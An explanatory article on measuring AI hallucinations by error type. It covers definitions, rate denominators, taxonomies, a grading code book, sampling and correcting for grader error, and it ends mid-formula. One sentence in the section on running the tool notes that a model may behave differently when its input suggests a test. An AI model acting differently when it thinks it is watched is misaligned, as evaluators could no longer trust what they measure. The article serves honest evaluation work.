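# Hallucination profiles of AI models: measuring which errors a tool makes and using the result to decide on deployment

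## What a hallucination profile is and why a single score is not enough

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue any text it receives. Chatbots, research assistants and document summarisers run on such models, and their output reads fluently whether or not it is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

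Buyers often see a product's hallucination rate given as a single percentage, on a leaderboard or in a launch announcement. A product that invents references can have the same rate as one that cites correctly but gets the figures wrong. A hallucination profile reports each type of error separately.

### Two yardsticks

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. This definition uses two standards, truth about the world and faithfulness to a supplied text. A model fails the first if it names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. For the second, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article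 reports that the agency approved it in 2019.

An answer can count as a hallucination by one standard and not by another. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is told "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. These standards developed at different times. In early work on machine translation, "hallucination" meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied the word to any passage that the document did not support, even a true one, and as models became more capable it came to cover false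 statements about the world in general.

Liu and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to state what counts as the truth, what part of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Otherwise, a claim that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has no clear meaning. In their scheme, only a false claim is a hallucination, and a claim that nobody can evaluate counts as unknown. The definition above is stricter for work with documents. It counts an unsupported sentence in a summary as a hallucination even if the sentence is true, because the reader will assume it came from the document.

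The words "presents as fact" matter too. A model that declines to answer, admits that it does not know or asks for missing information has abstained, and abstention is not hallucination. Much of the research blurs this line. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Of these, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so. Most of the papers report one undifferentiated error rate. (Finer divisions of hallucination exist in great number, and they overlap.)

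### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to how models are first trained and how they are later tested. Developers first train a model to reproduce the statistical patterns of text. Spelling follows patterns, so spelling errors disappear with enough data, but birthdays follow none. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted in this way must produce errors at a rate at least roughly twice that at which it would misjudge whether a given output is valid, less some correction terms. For arbitrary facts, this sets a minimum error rate: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage that because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for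 either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten well-known benchmarks that they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Web search reduces errors, but when it finds nothing useful, a guess can still raise the model's score.

Some errors have causes other than the rarity of a fact. In the later, peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that models have been notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles tend to appear many times in training text, on web pages and in other people's reference lists. They suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a catalogue of titles. Miscounting the letters in a word has a different cause, since models process text in chunks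 of several characters rather than letter by letter. If errors have different causes, a change in training that fixes one kind may not fix another, and two models with equal error totals could make different kinds of errors.

### What a profile looks like

A hallucination profile is a table of a tool's error rates by error type and task, each with its margin of uncertainty. The table below uses invented figures to compare the profiles of two tools, A and B. Each tool answered 1,000 research questions that call for references and wrote 1,000 summaries of supplied financial reports. A grader (the person or model that labels the outputs) classified each faulty output by its most serious error. "Reference failure" means that the cited source does not exist or that the citation misidentifies it. The summaries cite nothing, so their reference failure cell is empty.

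| Tool and task | Reference failure | Wrong number | Other false or unsupported statement | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, research questions | 9% ± 1.8 | 1% ± 0.6 | 2% ± 0.9 | 12% ± 2.0 |
| A, summaries | – | 2% ± 0.9 | 2% ± 0.9 | 4% ± 1.2 |
| B, research questions | 1% ± 0.6 | 2% ± 0.9 | 1% ± 0.6 | 4% ± 1.2 |
| B, summaries | – | 9% ± 1.8 | 3% ± 1.1 | 12% ± 2.0 |

Over all 2,000 outputs, each tool has an error in 8%, so a leaderboard would show a tie. But a library that wants reading lists should prefer B, which gets a reference wrong in 1 answer out of 100, compared with 9 for A. An accounts department that wants summaries should prefer A. The tools tie only because the outputs are split evenly between the two tasks. If nine outputs in ten were summaries, A would err in 4.8% of its work and B in 11.2%. Some differences in the table could easily be chance, such as the gap between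 2% and 1% in the fourth column for research questions.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. Some errors are also easier to catch. A script can look up every reference, but a person may have to reread the report to catch a wrong figure in a fluent summary. Fully accounting for both harm and ease of detection could change the choice between A and B again.

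### Why the unit is the tool

Each row of the table describes a tool, which is a model as deployed, including the model version, instructions, reasoning setting, and access to search and documents. The table lists tools rather than models because error rates can change substantially while the model stays the same.

A model's error rate can depend heavily on its instructions. In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. When the prompt did not mention scoring, the model got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and did not answer the other 63.2%. When the prompt said that wrong answers carried no penalty and that the model should make its best guess, the error rate nearly quadrupled to 76.7%, with 21.8% right and 1.5% unanswered. The same change raised the older o4-mini's error rate only from 76.8% to 79.3%, because it was already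 answering almost every question. The effect of instructions varies by model, so a fixed correction to published scores cannot account for it.

Other settings matter too, though the published evidence on them is thinner and mostly comes from developers. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%* reports OpenAI's finding that the model reduced hallucinations by 26.8% when it used the web and by 19.7% when it relied on its own knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's gains over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were especially large at very low reasoning settings. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, says in Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that a score reflects the exact model checkpoint, its configuration, the software around it and the grading.

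### A rate and its denominator

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and within a week it had two very different hallucination rates. OpenAI's launch post gave 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% and then back by the following evening, as Forlini reported. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, measured 51% at the model's highest effort setting. The two figures are compatible because they come from different tests, and the 51% is not a share of all the questions.

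For short questions with one right answer, at least three denominators are in use. The effect shows in a small set of results from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%. For o4-mini the figures were 24%, 75% and 1%. Division gives the rest:

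| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| answers given (wrong-answer share) | 54% | 76% |
| questions not answered correctly (conditional hallucination rate) | 33% | 99% |

By the first measure, o4-mini is almost three times as bad as its successor, but by the wrong-answer share it is only 1.4 times as bad. The wrong-answer share measures the risk to someone who reads only the answers a tool does give. On these questions, even the more cautious model was wrong more often than right when it answered. The conditional hallucination rate measures what the tool does when it lacks the right answer.

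Artificial Analysis reports the conditional rate in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and the 51% is one of these rates. A conditional rate can mislead anyone who reads it as the chance of a wrong answer. Suppose a tool gives seven wrong answers to 100 questions. If it got 10 right and declined 83, its conditional rate is 8%. If it got 90 right and declined three, the rate is 70%. This helps explain how LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis lists for version 1.1 of the test, at 8%, close behind two versions of Google's Gemini 4 at 4%.

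Some papers use more than one denominator. *FactNet* (2026), which presents a large multilingual database of facts, counts wrong answers as a share of the questions that a model did not refuse. But its breakdown for GPT-4o is 22.4% wrong, 74.9% correct and 2.5% refused. These figures add up to 99.8%, so they must be shares of all questions.

For longer answers, an evaluator can also choose whether to count wrong claims or answers that contain an error. A claim is a single checkable statement within an answer. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors fall independently, about 18% of ten-claim answers will contain at least one error; if the errors are concentrated in a few answers, far fewer will. The choice affects how large an improvement looks and can even reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that individual claims are 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but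 full responses are only 18% less likely to contain an error. In a chart of older models, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, o3 has a slightly lower share of wrong claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher share of responses with at least one major wrong claim (22.0% against 20.6%). The gaps are small, but o3 also made more correct claims per response, and an answer with more claims has more chances to contain an error.

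The choice of test questions can affect a hallucination rate as much as the way the rate is calculated. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI warns in the card that the resulting rates should be much higher than those in ordinary use. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the card does not give the number of test items.

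### Whether the differences are worth measuring

Measuring hallucination profiles makes sense only if tools differ in the kinds of error they make and the differences last long enough to act on.

There is a reasonable case that a buyer needs only one good general score. Models that do better on one measure tend to do better on others. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both OpenAI's measure (4.2% against 12.2%) and Artificial Analysis's conditional rate (51% against 92%), so a buyer choosing between those two could have used either number and ignored the denominator. In September 2026, the strongest general models also led the combined AA-Omniscience score, which adds points for right answers and deducts them for wrong ones. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 43. A profile, by contrast, requires enough graded outputs to fill every cell of the table, and a new model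 version may arrive before anyone has finished grading.

The same firm nevertheless advises choosing a model based on the demands of the use case when knowledge is important. On version 1.1 of its test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and Gemini 4 has the lowest hallucination rate. These results show that the models differ in how readily they abstain, but not whether they make different types of false statement.

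Early evidence is mixed on whether models differ in the types of errors they make. In *HalluScore* (2026), a test with Arabic questions, plain factual errors were the most common type for every model, and every model made mistakes on questions with a false premise. A few models, including Grok 4 and Claude Opus, gave partly wrong answers more often than the others, apparently because they elaborated beyond what the question needed, but the rates were low and the differences small. *FactNet* sorts wrong answers into confused entities (34%), substituted dates (28%) and distorted values (24%). That breakdown shows that there are different types of errors, but not whether their proportions vary between models. A harder test is to measure the same tools again on new questions and see whether each tool's first profile predicts its second better than its total score does.

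## Choosing the error categories

The error types are the columns of a hallucination profile, and whoever builds the profile has to define them before anyone grades an answer. Suppose a tool summarises a contract and gives the notice period as 60 days when it is 30. A grader could label this error "conflicts with a supplied text", which identifies the standard the statement fails to meet. The label "wrong number" would describe what is visible in the summary, and "faulty reasoning" would be a guess about what went wrong inside the model. Researchers have built classification schemes on all three principles, and the schemes suit different users.

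### Sorting by yardstick

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, divides hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, as when a summary contradicts its source or adds something the source does not contain. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it.

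This scheme separates hallucination from factuality, which is whether an answer is true about the world. If a model repeats a falsehood it learned in training, the answer is false but is not a hallucination. A model trained before the 2024 Olympics could name Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Games and still be consistent with its training data. Bang and colleagues separate the two problems because they have different remedies. Making a model decline more often will reduce hallucination but will not supply missing facts, whereas giving it access to retrieved documents can.

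Papers define intrinsic and extrinsic errors differently, so anyone comparing published figures needs to check the definitions. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, uses an older distinction in which an intrinsic error contradicts the source document and an extrinsic error adds something the source cannot confirm. *HALoGEN* (2025) uses similar definitions and reports that, in summaries by stronger models, 83% of errors were intrinsic and 17% extrinsic. Under the definitions of Bang and colleagues, that 17% would also be intrinsic, because the added facts do not appear in the source. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) uses "intrinsic" in another sense, tracing intrinsic hallucinations to internal inconsistency.

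The larger difficulty for a deployer is that few people outside the developer can inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by generating questions from Wikipedia pages, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on them. A company whose staff ask about its own pension plan cannot assume that the model trained on the plan's documents. It also makes no difference to a misled employee whether the falsehood was in the training data. The half of the scheme that concerns the input is still useful, because a grader can compare the answer with the supplied document.

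### Sorting by visible form

Other schemes describe the faulty words themselves. *HAD* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025) defines 11 categories. Seven concern the input or the answer's consistency: doing the wrong task, missing a requirement such as length or tone, contradicting the supplied text, adding unsupported information, omitting information, self-contradiction and incoherent structure. The other four concern the outside world: a fact recalled wrongly, a fact misinterpreted or confused with another, an invented entity, and an invented claim about a real entity, such as a made-up quotation. Whether something is an error can depend on the task, since an unsupported addition is a fault in a summary but not in a short story.

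Some of these categories are easier to apply than others. Xu and colleagues give the example of an answer that lists TF-IDF, a formula for weighting words, among three pre-trained language models. They label this a recall error, but a grader could just as well call it a confusion between two kinds of method. Their detection model, trained on the scheme, told faulty outputs from sound ones 89% of the time but did badly on recall errors and misinterpreted facts. It often passed both as correct, which they attribute mainly to a lack of background knowledge, and it also mistook one for the other.

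Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, went further and marked the exact characters that were wrong. They put 4,000 Arabic questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography to a single model, Fanar-1-9B-Instruct. One question asked which sura of the Qur'an has two places for prostration. The model named the right sura but gave the verses as 18 and 29, when the second should be 77, so only the number 29 is marked as an error. The study found 2,419 separate errors in 1,789 answers, and 22% of the faulty answers had more than one error, which a single label per answer would not have shown.

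Their scheme has five broad types, which they divide into 22 narrow ones:

| Broad type | Meaning | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | a wrong name, date, number or other fact | 58.9% |
| Context inconsistency | a claim that the evidence does not support, or a wrong source for it | 27.4% |
| Factual fabrication | an invented entity, event, source or explanation | 11.1% |
| Nonsensical or irrelevant response | no usable answer | 1.5% |
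| Logical inconsistency | an invalid inference, self-contradiction or false denial | 1.1% |

The mix of errors varied sharply by subject. Factual contradictions made up 93% of the errors in science, context inconsistencies made up 61% in Islamic knowledge, and fabrications reached 29% in geography. The model and its settings were the same throughout, so a profile that pooled the four subjects would not have described any of them well. But the percentages are weak evidence about other tools, because Bekhouche and colleagues drew both the errors and the categories from one Arabic-centred model.

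### Sorting by presumed cause

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, set out to measure why models fail. They define four dimensions:

- **Knowledge error:** the model has stored incorrect or outdated information.
- **Knowledge missing:** the model lacks the information that the question requires.
- **Reasoning error:** the model has the facts but combines them wrongly.
- **Instruction-following error:** the model has the knowledge and can reason with it, but its output breaks an explicit constraint, such as a word limit.

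They do not read the cause off the answer. Instead, they choose questions on which, as far as possible, only one thing can go wrong. Questions for missing knowledge concern fictional entities, private matters or recent news, for example, while reasoning questions supply the necessary premises. The test has 9,448 questions in 65 sub-tasks, and Wu and colleagues ran it on 24 models. Their hallucination rate is 100 minus the model's score. Two of the leading models at the time came out almost level overall:

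| Questions designed to expose | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge errors | 13.8% | 16.3% |
| Missing knowledge | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| Reasoning errors | 19.7% | 17.2% |
| Instruction-following errors | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| Average of the four | 13.9% | 14.3% |

Gemini's rate was twice Claude's where knowledge was missing, but about a third lower on instructions. With around 2,000 questions or more in each group, differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance. These results are better evidence than the breakdowns of wrong answers in *HalluScore* and *FactNet* that models with similar totals can have different weaknesses. However, they come from one round of testing, and one of the four dimensions, instruction-following, is not about hallucination in the ordinary sense, since an answer can exceed its word limit without stating anything false.

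Wu and colleagues also tested whether a remedy for one weakness makes another worse. They took Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and trained it further on worked solutions to maths problems. Its error rate fell from 95% to 89% in maths, but rose from 43% to 67% on knowledge errors, from 12% to 30% on missing knowledge and from 35% to 62% on instructions. A test of maths alone would have shown only the improvement. The version trained to follow instructions did slightly better than the base model on knowledge errors and instructions but no better in maths. Putting more worked examples in the prompt changed little. A developer with a larger model and more varied training data might avoid the losses from the maths training.

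The scheme is weaker for diagnosing individual errors. Each question has the same label for all 24 models, although one model may answer wrongly because it stored the fact incorrectly and another because it never learned it. A model can also fail a reasoning question because it misread the instructions. A deployer can use the results to compare models on different kinds of question, but not to determine why its own tool gave a particular wrong answer.

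### How a list of errors changes what experts find

The choice of categories affects what graders notice. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) used Mixtral, an open model small enough to run on local machines, to build a system that answers questions about scientific papers. Two scientists on the team wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on the answers. The team sorted the comments into 20 error patterns under seven headings: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis across papers, formatting faults and system failures. At first the scientists and the model's developer had 49 labels between them and shared only 20. The developer looked more at whether the system had extracted information from the text, while the scientists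 looked more at whether the answer met scholarly standards.

Ten other scientists then each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. They first commented freely on the answers, then worked through an inventory of about 30 questions, including whether every detail of a citation was correct. Before using the inventory, all ten noticed misinterpretations of their papers, but only one noted errors in citation details. With the inventory, eight did, according to the paper's table, though the text lists only five.

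The inventory always came second, so some of the gain could be due to a second look. That is unlikely to explain most of it, because the second round added nobody to the five scientists who had noticed self-contradictions or the four who had noticed confused references. Citation errors are easy to confirm but tedious to look for, and even people reading about their own work mostly did not look. An organisation that asks its staff to report "anything wrong" will probably undercount these errors. However, a very long list can be tiring to use, as the scientists found with this one.

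### Which categories a deployer can use

A deployer usually has the question, the answer and whatever sources the tool cited or received. The categories should therefore describe errors that a grader can see in that material. They should be distinct enough that two graders working separately would usually assign an error to the same one. The errors in each category should also call for a particular check or cause a particular kind of harm, since otherwise there is no reason to count them separately.

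Causes don't work as error categories because they aren't visible in the output. A wrong date for a merger looks the same whether the search returned an old page or the model misread a good one, never learned the date, or learned it wrongly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose an open system partly because a closed commercial one would not have let them tell such failures apart. They also left system failures out of the inventory because the scientists would have needed technical knowledge of language models to identify them.

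Keeping error categories distinct partly means leaving out labels that describe an error's effect. Martin-Boyle and colleagues dropped the label "misleading" because many different errors can mislead a reader.

Very fine categories are hard to apply consistently. Bekhouche and colleagues report that agreement was 0.92 on whether an answer contained an error but 0.80 on the error's narrow type (on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). *HalluScope* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, reports that annotators usually agreed that a passage was wrong but sometimes differed on the type of error. Narrow categories also need more data. If a tool errs in 8% of 1,000 answers, dividing the 80 faulty answers among 22 types gives an average of fewer than four per type, which is too few to compare two tools. With seven types, the average would be about 11, and the common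 types would have many more.

None of these labels measures harm, so it needs separate attention. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* argues that the usual taxonomies classify the text but leave out its effect on the reader. A reader may discount one false claim and act on another with the same label. The simplest solution is to add a second mark beside each label to show whether the error could change what the reader does.

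A serious argument for recording causes anyway is that they point to remedies. Kim and colleagues accept that nobody can verify from outside what a model knows, so they propose instead asking the question again in about ten wordings that add no hints. If any wording produces the right answer, a change of prompt or settings may fix the error. If none does, the tool probably needs an outside source or retraining. The remedies they re-evaluated worked far better where some rewording had succeeded. A deployer that runs its own document search can also log the passages the model received, which shows whether the search or the model was at fault.

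These are good reasons to investigate the causes of errors that prove common or serious after the count, but not to make causes the columns of the profile. Asking every question ten more times is expensive, and a buyer choosing between two finished products may be unable to repair either. Visible categories can also suggest remedies. Martin-Boyle and colleagues recommend checking citations, numbers and equations where answers are incorrect, and prompting for more detail where they are incomplete.

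### A code book

A code book is the list of categories and rules that graders follow. The one below has seven categories and draws on several of the schemes. Graders work down the table and give each faulty claim the first label that fits.

| Category | When it applies | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reference failure | A cited source does not exist, or the citation misidentifies it. | Look it up in a catalogue or database. |
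| Wrong number | A figure, date or unit differs from the source or from the established value. | Compare the values; a script can do part of this. |
| Overstated interpretation | The underlying facts are right, but the conclusion is more certain, more general or more causal than they allow. | Have someone who knows the subject compare the conclusion with the evidence. |
| Support failure | The cited or supplied source exists but does not say what the tool claims, in a way not covered above. | Read the relevant passage. |
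| Other false statement | The claim rests on no cited or supplied source and is false. | Consult independent sources. |
| Unflagged assumption | The question is ambiguous or has a false premise, and the tool answers without saying so. | Compare the answer with the question. |
| Omission | The answer leaves out something that the task required and that could change the reader's conclusion. | Use a list of required points written before grading. |

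The order matters because some categories overlap. A wrong figure in a summary and an overstated conclusion are both also support failures. They have their own rows because they call for different checks, but they can be added back to get the total number of support failures. Overstatement has no category of its own in the schemes described above; the closest is "invalid inference" in the scheme of Bekhouche and colleagues.

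Omissions and unflagged assumptions can occur in answers that contain no false sentences, so they have their own columns and don't count toward the hallucination rate. If an answer repeats a false premise as fact, the grader labels that claim as well. The grader records an abstention as an outcome rather than an error, and marks a claim that nobody can check as unknown.

Hedged errors, which are wrong answers given with hesitation or doubt, also need a rule. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared test for systems that detect hallucinations, instructed its annotators to count them as errors but not as hallucinations. A deployer can do the same and tally them separately, provided that the tool expresses doubt about the specific claim and doesn't just carry a standing notice that it can make mistakes.

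In this invented example, a company has tried a four-day week in its call centre and, separately, in its warehouse. A manager gives the tool the evaluation report and asks whether the trial worked and whether EU working-time rules would apply at the Oslo office.

| Part of the answer | What the grader finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "The trial covered 62 staff for six months." | The report agrees. | No error |
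| "Sick days fell from 5.1 to 3.4 per person." | The report gives 4.3, not 3.4. | Wrong number |
| "A shorter week therefore makes staff healthier." | The report warns that a mild winter may explain the fall. | Overstated interpretation |
| "The report recommends extending the scheme." | It makes no recommendation. | Support failure |
| "A Leeds trial had the same result (Harmon and Oyelaran, 2022)." | No such paper exists. | Reference failure |
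| "EU working-time rules apply in Oslo because Norway is in the EU." | The rules do apply, but through the European Economic Area; Norway is not an EU member. | Other false statement |
| Whole answer | It covers only the call centre and does not say so. | Unflagged assumption |
| Whole answer | It leaves out a 9% rise in overtime costs. | Omission |

The sentence about Oslo reaches the right conclusion for a false reason, which still counts as an error. Bekhouche and colleagues likewise label an answer as hallucinated when its main point is right but its supporting evidence is wrong. The sentence about Leeds requires separate checks of the reference and the trial. The reference failed the check, but the trial may have taken place, so the grader looks for other evidence of it and enters "unknown" if there is none.

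If the profile counts faulty answers rather than faulty claims, the grader also has to pick the most serious label for each answer. For a manager deciding whether to extend the scheme, the most serious error is probably the invented recommendation, though someone setting the budget could reasonably choose the missing overtime costs.

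## From a sample of questions to error rates with margins

Once the code book is ready, an evaluator fills in the profile by drawing questions, running the tool on them, grading the answers and estimating how far off the resulting rates could be. Graders make mistakes too, so the share of answers they flag is rarely the tool's true error rate.

### Drawing the questions

The questions should come from the organisation's own work: the logs of a pilot, requests that staff sent to a help desk, or documents that someone had to summarise. Invented test questions tend to lack the typing errors, odd phrasing and gaps in context found in real requests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) likewise recommends that the prompts, style of interaction and difficulty of a test approximate those of ordinary use.

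The most common requests would dominate a simple random sample, so it is usually better to group the records by task and by how serious an error would be, then draw a set number at random from each group. To get the overall error rate, the evaluator then has to weight each group's rate by its share of all requests. Suppose 90% of requests are routine and 10% are high-stakes, and the evaluator draws 300 of each. The tool errs in 15 of the routine answers (5%) and 36 of the high-stakes ones (12%). Pooling the 600 answers gives 8.5%, but the error rate in use is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 12%, or 5.7%.

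Some high-stakes questions, such as those about a drug recall or a contract under foreign law, are so rare that the records contain none. Specialists can write a few dozen of these. Their results belong in a separate row, because nobody knows how often such questions will arrive and therefore how much weight to give them in the total.

The questions and answers should stay private, because a model may have trained on published ones and a tool with web access may find the answers online.

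The final test should not include questions used to adjust the tool's instructions. The Network calls failing to separate the two sets "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in drawing out what a model can do. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. That split suits someone who wants to get the best performance from a model. If the tool's settings are already fixed, nearly all the questions should go into the final test, because more questions give narrower margins.

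### Running the tool

The test has to use the tool exactly as staff will, with the same settings. The hosting company can also matter, because the International Network points out that providers may serve the same model with different input length limits, or with its numbers stored less precisely to save memory. The questions should also look like ones a user would send, since a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test.

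A first run of about 20 questions can catch broken document links and answers that stop halfway with little effort. In the full run, the log should keep every input and output, the passages the tool retrieved, the date, the model version, the provider and all the settings. If a model does the grading, the log should also include its inputs and outputs. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether a surprising rate came from the tool or the grader.

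### Splitting answers into claims

A grader can mark a short answer as a whole. Longer answers often mix true and false statements, so the grader first splits them into claims. For example, "The 2019 Act, which Parliament amended in 2022, caps the fee at £500" contains a claim about the amendment and another about the cap. Each claim has to make sense alone, so in "it caps the fee at £500" the grader replaces "it" with the name of the Act.

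Software can split answers into claims well, at least for answers with citations. For *HALLUHARD*, a test with questions on law, research, medicine and programming, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) compared a model's list of claims from ten answers with the lists that two postgraduates made from the same answers. The model extracted 128 claims. It missed none that the postgraduates had found, included three valid ones that both had overlooked, and included one it should have left out.

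The instructions for splitting also determine which errors a grader can find. Fan and colleagues extract only claims that come with a citation, so the grader never sees false statements that lack one. This suits a test of citations, but a profile built this way would have an empty column for "other false statement". They grade code as a whole, because a function that looks invented on its own may be defined a few lines earlier. Splitting prose can cause a similar problem if it separates a claim from the condition that made it true.

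### Checking claims against sources

The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) is a common way to automate the checking. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a model splits the answer into claims and writes a Google query for each one. After five searches, the model decides whether the results support the claim.

SAFE reads only the snippets that a search engine displays. This often works for facts that an encyclopedia states in a sentence, but not for a detail in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long paper. SAFE can mark a true claim as unsupported because the relevant passage never appeared, or accept a false one because an ambiguous snippet seemed to support it. In one case, SAFE rejected a claim about a physics review's discussion of a rare particle decay. The full text supported the claim, but the snippets showed only the review's general subject.

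The HalluHard grader opens the sources to check each claim. A model plans up to five rounds of search, with five candidate sources in each, and stops when it has enough evidence. It typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF per round. A second program picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and a model then judges separately whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If that model cannot decide, the claim goes to another model that can search the web freely.

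To test the grader, Fan and colleagues had the two postgraduates label more than 120 claims from the ten answers on research questions. This took them about ten hours. The table shows how often they agreed with each other, and how often three automatic graders agreed with their joint verdict:

| Comparison | Reference is correct | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One person and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
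| HalluHard grader and people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and people | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and people | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three graders do well on references. On support, the HalluHard grader's verdicts are closest to those of the human graders, and about half the cases that it got right and SAFE got wrong were due to insufficient context. But a difference of six percentage points on about 120 claims is only about seven claims, all from ten answers. The test is good evidence that reading full sources helps, but it cannot show by how much. In a further check on legal questions, one person agreed with 94% of the HalluHard grader's verdicts on references and 86% of those on support.

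Many of the remaining disagreements were about strictness. The HalluHard grader rejected a reference because its page range ended at 644 instead of 645, but the human graders accepted it. One of the two postgraduates wanted the source to use the claim's own terms, while the other accepted a clear paraphrase. A rule in the code book can settle such cases, but better software won't. The evaluator should have two people grade a sample separately, discuss their disagreements, and add rules before the main grading begins.

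### How often the grader is wrong

Agreement is a poor summary of a grader's accuracy when errors are rare. If 9% of answers contain an error, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 91% of the time. Two other figures are more useful:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of faulty answers that the grader flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of sound answers that it passes.

The evaluator finds both figures by having people grade a sample of the same answers and treating their verdicts as the truth. The figures can vary by error type, because a grader that is good at spotting invented references may be bad at spotting overstated conclusions.

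Models vary greatly as graders. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked many models for a biography of himself and marked their mistakes. He then gave five of those models the biographies and a list of known false statements, and asked which statements appeared in each text. The weakest grader, GPT-4o-mini, found 34% of the false statements present, and only a quarter of its flags were right. Gemini 3 Pro found 88%, and 99% of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.5 found 92% but raised more false alarms than Gemini. Biographies of one man are a small test, and these graders had an easier job than most because they were told which statements were false.

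A grader can even do worse than chance. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six methods of detecting hallucinations on answers from small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of the methods, including one that used a model as a judge, tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. This may not happen with larger models, but an evaluator who skipped the human check would not have noticed it.

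### Correcting the flagged rate

If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are known, a formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen correction, turns the flagged rate into an estimate of the true one:

true error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 12% of 1,000 answers, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated error rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80, or 8.75%. At that rate, about 88 answers are faulty, and the grader flags 74 of them and misses 13 (figures are rounded). It also wrongly flags 5% of the 912 sound answers, or 46, which brings the total flagged to 120, or 12% of the sample.

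False alarms matter more as errors become rarer. Suppose only 1% of answers misidentify a reference and the same grader checks only for that error. Of 1,000 answers, it flags eight or nine of the ten faulty ones and about 50 sound ones, so roughly six in seven flags are wrong. For a narrow error category in the profile, the uncorrected flag count may therefore mostly reflect the grader's mistakes.

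Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to model graders and give a margin for the result. They work with the share of correct answers; the version here uses the share of faulty ones. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is:

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

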